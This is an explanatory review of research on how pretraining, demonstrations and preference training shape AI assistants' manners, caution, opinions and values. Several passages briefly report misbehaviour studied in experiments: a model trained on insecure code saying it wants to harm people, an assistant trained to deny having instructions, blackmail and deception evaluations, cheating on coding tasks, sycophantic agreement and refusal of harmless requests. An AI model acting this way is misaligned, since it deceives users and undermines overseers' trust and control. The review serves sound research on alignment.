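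The percentages also make the change look smaller than it is. Suppose a base model opens 2 per cent of its replies with "Thank", and then writes each of the next three tokens of "Thank you for sharing" with 90 per cent probability. The full phrase then opens about 1.5 per cent of its replies. If post-training raises the first probability to 80 per cent and leaves the others unchanged, the phrase opens 58 per cent of replies. In a reply of 150 tokens, only one token has shifted, which is under 1 per cent of the text, but a rare opening has become the usual one. This also helps explain why the frame has such a strong effect, since the words that decide the tone come first, when the model has only the prompt to work from.

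The method also makes agreement more likely by showing the base model the tuned model's reply so far at each position. By the twentieth token, the base model is continuing a text that has already thanked the user and started a numbered list, so it predicts more of the list. The method therefore measures how well a base model can continue a courteous reply, but gives much less evidence of whether it would have started one.

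In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained models on the answers from ordinary demonstrations, without the questions. Human evaluators rejected 94 per cent of the untuned Gemma 2 9B's responses to 805 test instructions. After training on answers only, the same model produced acceptable responses 90 per cent of the time, averaged over three datasets. An untuned model that "behaves almost identically" to an assistant on Lin and colleagues' measure therefore fails nearly every time when it has to write a response from scratch, and training on example replies fixes most of those failures.

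The method worked for refusals too. An and colleagues mixed between 100 and 500 safety examples into a set of about 1,000 answers. The refusals explained which kind of request the assistant wouldn't help with, but the training data left out the requests themselves. The model went on to refuse unsafe requests from four test sets at rates approaching those of models trained on both requests and answers, and it didn't wrongly refuse harmless ones noticeably more often. So the model could already recognise which requests a refusal of that kind would fit, but it lacked the refusals themselves, and someone had to write their wording and policy.

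Training on full pairs still had an advantage. When people compared answers from the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they called most of the comparisons ties, but when they had a preference, they chose the version trained on pairs several times as often as the other. An and colleagues found that in these cases it tended to choose a format that suited the request better. This could matter for manners, because being able to write warmly is less useful than doing so when it fits, as in a wedding poem but not in an answer about train times. Models seem to learn some of this from seeing which replies people gave to which messages.

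Neither experiment settles where the manners come from. GPT-4 wrote the answers in one of An and colleagues' datasets, so the model was learning how to sound from an earlier assistant. All of these tuned models also had fairly light post-training by 2026 standards. The word-by-word figures are for Llama 2 and Mistral, and a newer model trained with long reinforcement learning may differ more from its base model.

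### A character already in the text

On the selection view, these results suggest that post-training mostly selects which character the model plays. Marks and colleagues draw much of their support from cases where narrow training had broad effects. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code that users had asked for, it began to say it wanted to harm people. A person who sabotages a colleague's code is more likely to be malicious in general, and the model had moved towards that kind of person.

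The most persuasive evidence comes from a variation on the experiment in which the user's message openly asks for insecure code. Training on the same code then no longer makes the model malicious. The model is trained to produce the same output in both versions, and only what that output implies about the writer has changed. This difference is hard to explain if training just strengthens particular strings of words.

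On this view, training an assistant to be polite can also affect its honesty. Marks and colleagues consider how to train an assistant to keep its developer's instructions confidential. It could tell a user who asks that it doesn't know of any instructions, or that it can't share them. Both answers are polite and keep the instructions confidential, but Marks and colleagues expect training on the first to produce a character who is more willing to lie. By the same reasoning, raters who reward warm praise for a bad poem might think they are teaching tact while making the model slightly more dishonest in general.

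Lu and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found an "Assistant Axis" in models' internal activity. The assistant sits at one end, close to helpful, professional human types. The same axis exists in the base versions, where it seems to represent humans of that kind. Emotional conversations could push a model away from the assistant's end and make it behave less like an assistant. If post-training settles on a character near the helpful professionals, some professional caution might come with the role, as it does for people who take up a profession. Nobody seems to have tested this for the kind of caution that a user who reports a tight chest would meet, and developers also add caution deliberately later.

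Selection may not fully explain how tuned models behave. Marks and colleagues themselves accept that tuned models don't take all of their internal representations from pretraining, and comparisons of base and tuned models have found some features that exist only in the tuned ones. These features are a small minority, under 1 per cent in one study, but they often concern refusal, false claims by the user and questions about the model's emotions. An assistant's norms are most distinctive in these situations, so a small share of new features could account for a larger share of its manners and caution.

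Another reason is that post-training changes text outside the assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a pleasant task and a repugnant one, and let it write how the coin landed. In their printed example, it wrote that the coin landed on the pleasant task's side 88 per cent of the time and on the other side 1 per cent. Across fifty versions of the test, the base model gave the two sides roughly equal chances. The coin flip is in the user's message, so a model that merely predicted text and had learned who the assistant was should have left the coin fair.

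When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it did, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct, which no ordinary character would do. Marks and colleagues explain this as a failed attempt to play a consistent character, caused by the model having learned conflicting things about him. They may well be right, but if sensible conduct shows the character and strange conduct shows a bad performance of the character, it's hard to think of a reply that would refute their account. The insecure-code result is much better evidence, because there the account made a prediction that could have failed.

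LLaMA 1 is harder to reconcile with the view that post-training selects a character the web had already supplied. The best test of that view is a model whose web text contains no chatbots. Qwen and Gemma fit it well, since their base models refuse much as chat models do and share a refusal mechanism with their chat versions, but both came after ChatGPT. LLaMA 1 is the only one of these models that certainly predates ChatGPT, and its chat version's refusals looked different from the base model's and seemed to rely on a different mechanism. The first few companies to build an assistant may have partly created the character that developers now select so easily. Selection could then be a good description of how assistants get their norms today but a poor one of where the norms began.

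Marks and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that older text also contained artificial assistants. They mention features for Amazon's Alexa and for video game characters that become active when a model talks to a user. Alexa was polite long before ChatGPT was, but it didn't give people long explanations of why they shouldn't pick a lock.

### Changing the text

None of the comparisons so far in this section altered the pretraining text. Two experiments did alter it. They used the same documents but reached rather different conclusions.

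In the first, by Tice and colleagues, invented stories about well-behaved AI systems made bad choices much rarer, even after post-training. The effect of ordinary text is more relevant here. One of their four models trained on web text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with stories of hostile non-human minds. The team replaced the removed text, 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, with other documents from the same collection. This model chose the bad option 31 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. On a second set of questions, for which the team hadn't written any documents, the filtered model chose it 22 per cent of the time and the unfiltered model 40 per cent.

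The ordinary mix of web pages about AI affects how a base model expects an AI to act. Invented stories of badly behaved AI had a smaller effect, and none on the second set, perhaps because the web already held plenty of similar material.

Surprisingly little text was enough to have an effect. In one version, the team added 500 million tokens of good stories only during the last 1 per cent of base training. After post-training, that model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model trained on ten times as much of this material, spread throughout pretraining. If later text has more influence than earlier text, what developers add at the end of pretraining, often including instruction data, may affect a model's conduct much more than its share of the tokens suggests. A base model's behaviour would then be an even less reliable guide to what the model learned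 from the web.

The surviving effect comes with qualifications. Tice and colleagues' good model got slightly worse during post-training. They attribute this to the standard data, whose safety examples concern dangerous requests and abuse, while the test questions concern deception and power. Post-training aimed at the same behaviour as the test might have closed more of the gap. They also lacked the resources to repeat any run with a different random seed, although they varied the wording of the questions.

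OpenAI researchers then tried the same documents on a far more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of the model. After normal pretraining, one trained on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI, another trained on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third trained on neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which consisted of demonstrations and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't mask or amplify the effect of the documents.

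On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller and all three did much better than the small models had. That order did not hold across seven tests with free-form replies, which included one on whether the model followed OpenAI's published rules for its conduct and one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tended to elicit deception. On five of the seven, the version trained on stories about well-behaved AI and the version trained on stories about badly behaved AI scored about the same. The good stories helped in a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail. The version trained on the bad stories did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being.

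Models trained on either set of stories scored at least as well on every conversational test as the version trained on neither. OpenAI tentatively explains that training on either kind of story about AI misconduct makes the subject more salient to the model, which gives later training more to build on. When the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, the three versions didn't differ significantly on average. In all situations far from those in the stories, further reinforcement learning had more effect than the stories did.

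The two results are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI found some of the same effect on multiple-choice questions like the ones behind the stories, but little of it carried over into how the model talked. As possible reasons, the researchers suggest that 340 million tokens might be too few for a model of that size and that adding the text earlier might have worked better. Their post-training also rewarded correct answers and included no raters' judgements of tone, so the experiment doesn't show how pretraining text and raters compare in their influence on manners.

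Besides deleting or adding documents, developers can rewrite them. Work on safety pretraining by Maini and colleagues (2025) paraphrases undesirable text to put it into a proper context, and OpenAI's researchers cite this as a reason why exposure to bad examples can help. Tice and colleagues cite the same work for the related finding that models that have seen toxic content learn to represent it and end up safer. Together with the odd success of the bad stories, this suggests that models don't simply imitate what they read. Pretraining on many rude replies needn't produce a rude assistant, and it might even make rudeness easier for raters to train away.

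These experiments are only loosely related to everyday manners. The closest are Tice and colleagues' questions about sycophancy, which make up only part of their set, and OpenAI's well-being benchmark, whose twelve domains include health and law. Neither measured how often a model apologized, hedged or advised seeing a doctor.

The method would also be harder to apply to manners. A blocklist can find documents about AI because they contain a limited set of telltale words, and even so it flagged nearly a tenth of the data. Courtesy has no such set of words. People write "sorry" and "thank you" in furious arguments, and gentle criticism of a poem may contain neither. To remove good manners from web text before pretraining, a researcher would need a person or another model to judge the tone of billions of pages, and those judgments would depend on the judge's own norms.

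## Does the same preference data give different models the same values?

The two main explanations of an assistant's norms make opposite predictions about what happens when different models receive the same training data. Researchers have published three controlled experiments of roughly this kind since 2025, and the models stayed recognisably different in all of them. This is some evidence for the influence of web text, but it is weakened because two of the experiments started from models that their developers had already turned into assistants. Only one of the three experiments tested anything close to manners.

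### Love and freedom

Developers usually build a reward model by training an already post-trained language model on raters' choices. Christian and colleagues wanted to know how much of the language model's original leanings remain after this training.

Reward models are hard to compare because there are endless possible answers to score. Limiting answers to a single token avoids this, since a model's vocabulary is a fixed list. A researcher can ask "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", score every token as a reply, and rank them. In 2025 several of the same researchers did this with two reward models that one developer had built using the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

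Because one question doesn't prove much, the 2026 study used 54 versions of it, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Ten highly ranked public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored answers from a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words into agency, which covers a person's own goals (success, skill, freedom), and communion, which covers ties to other people (love, family, friendship). When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply gave "love" a high score wherever it appeared would have ranked it high on both lists.

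The difference is moderate, about 0.4 of a standard deviation, and it is only relative. Both groups had more communion words (about relationships) than agency words (about achievement) among their ten top-scoring tokens. The Gemma group averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama group averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst than the other group did, which fits the communion finding. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the group that ranked them higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst. That looks more like a tendency to score those words highly than a view about what they name.

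This first comparison also mixes family with size, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The later steps used models of similar size. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, before being made into reward models, gave to the same nouns as answers. The split between agency and communion appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, and in both it reversed for the "worst thing" questions. This is the paper's best evidence that the lean began in pretraining, though a company's pretraining text may already include assistant-like material.

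They also compared the two families directly, by running the formula for a finished assistant backwards. Given any two models, one can work out the reward that would turn the first into the second. For each answer it is, up to scale and a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. These ratios can be enormous for words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted them:

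$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. If Gemma answered "Love" 60 per cent of the time and Llama 20 per cent, the word would score about −0.44. For a junk token with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama, the ratio between the two is far larger, but the score is only about 0.0000035.

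When they applied this to the 85,517 tokens that the two small models share, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark for bold text. They repeated the calculation for all 21 pairings of the tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with Llama sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

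To test what preference data does to the lean, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, giving both the same preference pairs under the same settings. One of the datasets, Skywork, has about 77,000 preferences. They saved a copy of each model every thousand steps and ranked the vocabulary with each copy. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies as each model moved towards the other, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "marriages" and "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

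To test whether more data would remove the remaining difference between Llama and Gemma, Christian and colleagues trained further models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 preference pairs from a different collection, Unified Feedback. The number of pairs mattered much more than their source. They estimate that overcoming the difference takes about 100,000 pairs or more, though this figure is rough because each point on their chart is a single trained model.

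That is an ordinary amount of feedback for a developer. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, which gives roughly 200,000 pairs at six or more comparisons per ranking. If Llama and Gemma were the only evidence, it would be fair to conclude that an ordinary amount of feedback removes this lean.

That reading is too simple to account for Qwen. In an exploratory extension, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's. This lean did not weaken during training on the Skywork data and, if anything, seemed to strengthen. After about 100,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, there was still a gap between Qwen and each of the other two.

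Another team used more than 630,000 preferences to train two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, and a large gap between them also remained. The team's method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text and may preserve its leanings too, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of data volume alone.

If these leanings survive, they could affect a finished assistant through both its starting model and its reward model. The formula multiplies the starting model's odds by a factor that depends on the reward, and developers may build the reward model from the same family as the assistant. Suppose a Gemma-based starting model has twice the odds of giving a warm reply that a Llama-based one has, and a Gemma-based reward model scores warm replies half a point higher than a Llama-based one does. With β at 1, the Gemma assistant ends with 2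 × e^0.5, or about 3.3, times the Llama assistant's odds. Christian and colleagues note that penalising drift deals with only one of these two routes. They didn't train any assistants against their reward models, though, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

### Telling someone about their cake

A preference for "Love" over "Freedom" has little to do with how an assistant tells someone that a poem is bad. Murthy and colleagues tested something very close to the latter, using short scenarios that Yoon and colleagues had given to people in 2020. In one, somebody bakes a cake and asks a person who knows a lot about baking how it tasted. The scenario gives this person's private rating, from one to five stars. The model then picks what the person would say from eight remarks, which are four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing". Other scenarios replace the cake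 with a poem or a presentation.

Yoon and colleagues had also written a mathematical model of how a polite speaker chooses. The probability of a remark u, given a true opinion s, is

$$P(u \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha U(u,s)}, \qquad U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

U_inf is how informative the remark is, measured by the log probability that a listener who hears it guesses the true number of stars. U_soc is how kind it is, measured by the number of stars the listener would expect. U_pre is how well the remark shows the listener the balance of candour and kindness that the speaker wants to be seen to have. That balance is described by φ, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure candour. The three weights ω divide the speaker's concern among these aims, and α sets how strictly the speaker picks the best remark.

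To see what the weights do, suppose a speaker must call a one-star cake either "terrible" or "not amazing". A listener who hears "terrible" is 90 per cent sure that the cake deserves one star and expects 1.1 stars on average, while one who hears "not amazing" gives one star a 25 per cent chance and expects 2.5. We can leave out the goal of looking good and set α to 4, which is in the range that Murthy and colleagues fitted for commercial assistants. With a weight of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness, the speaker says "terrible" 95 per cent of the time. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the speaker says "not amazing" 79 per cent of the time. People in the original study who were trying to be both honest and kind tended to choose remarks like "not amazing" for a one-star cake, because they give some information and spare the baker's feelings.

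Murthy and colleagues worked backward from a language model's choices. They counted which remarks it chose for each star rating and calculated the weights that would make those choices likely. They separately asked the model whether each phrase was true of each rating, so that an odd understanding of "not good" wouldn't be mistaken for kindness.

A test like this hardly works on an untuned model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that three pretrained base models, given questions with numbered options, picked the first option for at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set, and the researchers left these answers out of their analysis of values. This is a practical reason to start from tuned models, although doing so makes the results harder to interpret.

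Murthy and colleagues trained models in eight combinations of starting model, feedback set and training method. The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the methods were DPO and PPO. The feedback sets were Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains human judgements and emphasises harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, which contains a model's judgements. The researchers chose starting models and feedback sets that they expected to be very different. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers in its feedback set, then did one pass of preference training.

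With every combination of preference dataset and training method, the Qwen model ended with more weight on information and less on looking good than the Llama model. It usually put less weight on kindness as well, though that gap was smaller. Both models put more weight on kindness after training on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback, especially under DPO, and more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback. The biggest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Later training changed each model less, and the two did not converge.

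The authors conclude that the starting model and its pretraining data "may have an outsized impact" compared with the feedback or the method. The hedge is appropriate because they compared these factors by looking at plotted curves and did not calculate how much of the variation each explains. Their error bars cover uncertainty in fitting the weights and differences between three wordings of the scenarios, but not how much the result would change if training were repeated with another random seed.

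The training method can strongly affect φ. With DPO, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1 on both feedback sets, while Llama kept a more balanced mixture. With PPO, all four combinations of model and feedback set ended near 0.7. Some of this agreement was built in, because all the PPO runs used the same reward model. Christian and colleagues include it in their list of ten reward models and identify it as built on Llama 3. A Llama-based model was therefore scoring Qwen's responses as well as Llama's, and any leanings it had inherited went into both assistants.

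Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the differences that persisted between them included whatever each company's raters, guidelines and demonstrations had taught. The study therefore can't support a conclusion about pretraining data in particular. It does show that one further round of feedback, with one pass through the data, doesn't erase what came earlier. The authors point out that the imitation stage may also have shrunk the original differences before preference training began.

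The higher weight on kindness after HH-RLHF is the closest these experiments come to showing that raters change an assistant's manners. The effect is modest and could come from the human judges or from the emphasis on harmlessness. Feedback sometimes has less effect. Bhatia and colleagues used the same two feedback sets and found that they barely changed the stances on contested topics that models had picked up from demonstrations.

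Murthy and colleagues also put the scenarios to assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, where they could change the prompt but not the training. When told to make the listener feel good instead of giving informative feedback, all three companies' models put less weight on information and more on looking good. These changes were larger than those seen in people who take on the same goal. Versions that reason before answering projected more candour by default, with φ about 0.2 higher than in versions that don't. The models therefore have a default balance of candour and kindness, but one sentence from a developer or a user can change it substantially.

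### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues did a full cross-tuning experiment with two base models that had no post-training, the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B and Google's older T5-11B. They took the dataset that each model's developers had used to tune it, and tuned both models on both datasets. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5's dataset, Flan, covers more than a thousand language tasks as single questions and answers. Both contain example answers rather than pairs of answers that someone has judged, so the study tests the related question of whether the same example answers make different base models alike.

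The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, they asked a model what share of some equipment a manager should allocate to a purpose. In another version, they first asked whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The model shows the bias if this irrelevant number raises its answer. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the bias people usually show, a negative score means its reverse, and a score within 0.088 of zero counts as no bias.

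Tuning two base models on each of two datasets, with three random seeds per combination, produced twelve models. Four of the biases, averaged over the seeds, show how much the results varied.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: the wording of the same facts changes the choice | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias: believable conclusions make arguments seem valid | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
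| Loss aversion: losses count for more than equal gains | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Social desirability: answers follow what seems acceptable | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Framing and belief bias depend almost entirely on the base model, while loss aversion depends on the dataset and hardly at all on the base model. Social desirability bias sounds the most like manners, but no combination of base model and dataset shows any. Results also varied considerably with the random seed. With three different seeds, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for the bias towards keeping things as they are.

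Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked whether the points group better by base model or by dataset. One measure they used, the silhouette score, compares a point's distance from others in its own group with its distance from the other group. It is 1 when the groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when the grouping is meaningless. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset 0.028, against 0.014 for random groups. A clustering algorithm given only the scores split the models into two groups that also scored 0.104. With 6,000 scores for individual test scenarios instead, grouping by base model scored 0.066 and grouping by dataset 0.034, and the algorithm sorted the models by base model with two exceptions.

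The base model clearly mattered more than the data, as the authors conclude, but 0.104 is a low score. On average, two models were about 11 per cent closer together if they shared a base and about 4 per cent closer if they shared a dataset. Most of the distance between any two models came from something else, including the seeds. The paper's heading "Biases primarily originate from pretraining" is a strong description of that result.

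The researchers' cost-saving probably also made the base models look more influential, because lighter tuning leaves more of the base model in place. They couldn't afford to retrain every parameter, so they used LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added parameters, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that this recovered at least 85 per cent of the gain on a standard knowledge test, but it recovered less of the biases. The original Flan-T5, tuned in full by its developers, scored 0.50 for belief bias and 0.44 for framing, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for their copies. The original tuned OLMo scored 0.35 for framing, so comparing the originals would slightly reverse the contrast in the first row of the table.

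Six fully tuned models that other groups had already released provide a partial answer. They were based on Llama 2 and Mistral and trained on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. These models also grouped much better by base model (a silhouette score of 0.096) than by dataset (0.014). The pattern therefore also appears in fully tuned models, although six models trained by different people with different recipes aren't a controlled test.

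### From leanings to manners

None of these experiments counted how often an assistant thanks, apologises or softens a criticism in its own words. Murthy and colleagues came nearest, but their models chose from eight ready-made remarks. In one of the three wordings, the models had to predict what another speaker would say, which tests their expectations about people as much as their own conduct. The researchers tried letting the models write the remarks, but the smaller models couldn't produce a set that covered the range from one star to five. Christian and colleagues have some evidence that their pattern extends beyond single words, because earlier searches for high-scoring replies of two and nine tokens gave similar results, but even nine tokens is much shorter than a courteous paragraph about a wedding poem.

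Another difficulty is that these researchers trained small models, with 2 to 11 billion parameters, and went through the data only once or twice. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between Llama and Gemma grows with model size, so the starting model would have more influence in a large assistant. But a commercial assistant also goes through far more post-training, which would reduce that influence. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

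A better reason to think that the starting model matters less for manners than for these values is that preference data compares manners more often. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the gap between two scores counts, so a pair of answers can teach a reward model only about the ways in which they differ. Few raters compare a reply that celebrates love with one that celebrates freedom, so a model can keep its old lean because little in the data opposes it. But in many pairs, whatever the question, one reply opens with thanks and the other doesn't, or one sends the user to a doctor and the other doesn't. Christian and colleagues assume that methods of this kind deal effectively with style, tone and harmful content, and they locate the lasting influence of pretraining in values. They didn't test that division, but it follows from how preference training works.

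The cake experiment is a partial check on this argument, since feedback about helpful and harmless answers might well affect how kindly a model describes a bad cake. The feedback shifted the weight on kindness in the same direction for both models. But the model that started out blunter stayed blunter, as we would expect from the formula when two models share a reward.

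## Which stage after pretraining changes conduct most?

Two studies concluded that a model's conduct is largely settled by the end of training on demonstrations. Bhatia and colleagues followed models' opinions through that stage and then through training on preference data. A Google DeepMind team, in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), compared Gemini models with and without the training steps that follow demonstrations. Neither study measured thanking, apologising or softening criticism.

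### Opinions settle early

Bhatia and colleagues began with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3. They used 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92 per cent of the time. They defined a shift as the change in a stance's average probability, so a rise in the neutral stance from 0.40 to 0.78 would be a shift of 0.38.

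The researchers trained each base model on one of two sets of demonstrations. WildChat has about 256,000 conversations, and Alpaca has about 47,000 short tasks that an older OpenAI model wrote and answered, starting from 175 human-written examples. On immigration, WildChat made the smallest Llama model more neutral by 0.38. This shift was nearly complete after 9 per cent of the training, or roughly 69,000 conversations, and may have happened sooner, because the researchers saved the model only every 500 steps. Alpaca made the same base model only 0.01 more neutral but 0.15 more supportive of immigration. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions.

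The researchers then trained the tuned models on preference data from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model and stops pushing the chosen and rejected answers apart once the chosen one leads by a set margin. The researchers call the effect on opinions minimal, which is fair compared with WildChat's effect but less so compared with Alpaca's. Most of the shifts they list for UltraFeedback were 0.2 or smaller, and the largest was 0.27, towards support for climate action under SimPO.

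They suspected the data was responsible, because the chosen and rejected answers in both datasets usually took almost the same stance. To test this, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They then made two versions of the data, marking every supporting answer as chosen in one and every opposing answer as chosen in the other. The table gives the results on immigration for the smallest Llama model after training on WildChat. The UltraFeedback rows appear to describe the same model.

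| Shift on immigration | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, after UltraFeedback | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Support, after pairs that favour support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Opposition, after UltraFeedback | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Opposition, after pairs that favour opposition | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |

DPO produced large shifts when the paired answers took different positions on the subject. On abortion, it moved this model 0.84 towards support or 0.90 towards opposition, depending only on which answers were labelled "chosen". Preference data can therefore override what a model learned from demonstrations.

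The results for PPO and SimPO are less clear, because the new pairs moved the model about as little as UltraFeedback had. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to restraints built into the methods (PPO's penalty for drifting and SimPO's margin), and they confirmed that a weaker penalty allows larger shifts under PPO. But there were only about a sixth as many new pairs as ordinary ones. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also 20 times as high for DPO and 40 times as high for demonstrations as it was for PPO and SimPO. Some of the apparent difference between stages may therefore come from step size.

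PPO also caused larger shifts when it followed training on Alpaca. In the smallest Llama model, the largest of these shifts was 0.54, towards opposing progressive economic policy. The paper reports identical shifts for a Qwen model, probably by mistake, so it's unclear which model the 0.54 describes.

### What a pair of answers can teach

Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference pairs differ mostly in length, tone and writing style, probably because of how developers collect them. If one model answers a question about immigration twice, both answers will tend to give the same balanced list of arguments, but one will be longer or friendlier.

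The arithmetic of a reward model shows how strongly this favours manners over opinions. Suppose that an answer's reward is the sum of the weights of its features, such as thanking the user or supporting immigration. Let f_k be 1 if an answer has feature k and 0 if it doesn't. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a set of pairs pushes the weight of feature k in proportion to

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(1-\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})\big)\,\big(f_k^{\text{chosen}}-f_k^{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

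A reward model learns about a feature only from pairs of answers that differ in it. For example, a set of 1,000 pairs might include 300 in which only one answer thanks the user and ten in which only one supports immigration. If raters choose the answer with the feature 180 times in the first group and six times in the second, they prefer both features equally strongly, at 60 per cent. At the start of training, when every answer has the same score, each of these pairs pushes the feature's value by a half, up if raters chose the answer with the feature and down if they didn't. The net push is (180 − 120)/2 = 30 for thanking and (6 − 4)/2 = 1 for supporting immigration, so the reward model learns to value thanks 30 times as fast.

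With enough training, both weights would reach log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which multiplies the odds of a reply by 1.5 if β is 1. But the weight on immigration would be based on ten verdicts. If one rater had chosen differently, so that seven of the ten agreed, that weight would have roughly doubled to 0.85.

A small effect of preference data on opinions therefore doesn't imply a small effect on manners.

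*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tracked several kinds of conduct as three small Pythia models and Llama 7B were trained to imitate the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, and then trained further with PPO or DPO. Toxic language rose slightly after the imitation stage and fell again after preference training, though the changes were small enough to be noise. The researchers attribute this pattern to the chosen answers being somewhat toxic themselves. An automatic scorer gave them an average of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.18 for the rejected answers. A model that imitates the chosen answers picks up their toxicity, and preference training then reduces it because the chosen answers are less toxic than the rejected ones.

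Demonstrations had a much larger effect on agreeing with the user. Li and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with stereotyped claims about groups of people. The rate of agreement rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8, mostly during the demonstration stage. They suspect that the models had learned to go along with whatever a user said, which would make this a change in manners rather than in belief. Preference training was mostly responsible for another lapse, in which a model repeated private information after the user had asked it not to share it.

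In this experiment the demonstrations were answers that raters had preferred, so the raters' choices influenced both stages. Even if training on demonstrations changes conduct most, that conduct can still come from the raters' preferences.

### Gemini without reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used small models and public datasets, but Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team used a commercial assistant's own training data. The team started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, and trained them on Gemini's usual mixture of demonstrations. It then compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and any other later stages.

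One set of tests presented dilemmas about an AI's conduct and recorded how often the model made the wrong decision and how often it realised it was being evaluated. Another counted how often the model refused harmless requests that look harmful and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. A coding task gave the model a chance to cheat. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and had other models flag unwanted behaviour in the replies. The models that had stopped after demonstrations scored much like the released ones across the tests, which the team hadn't expected.

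Only the refusal tests bear on professional caution. They suggest that raters' later judgements and reinforcement learning had little effect on how often Gemini refuses requests. The team doesn't claim this for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini, and says that many of the flags on user prompts are probably false positives.

The comparison also doesn't include untuned base models, so the team credits pretraining and demonstrations together and can't show how much each contributed. Refusal rates don't measure whether refusals were curt or kind, so later training may have changed the tone without changing the rate.

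It also matters who wrote the demonstrations, which the post doesn't explain. In a follow-up post, the same Google DeepMind team mentions a "teacher model", a model that writes answers for another to imitate. If Gemini's teacher had been through reinforcement learning, the demonstrations could have passed on the effects of that training to the new model, which would make reinforcement learning look less influential than it was.

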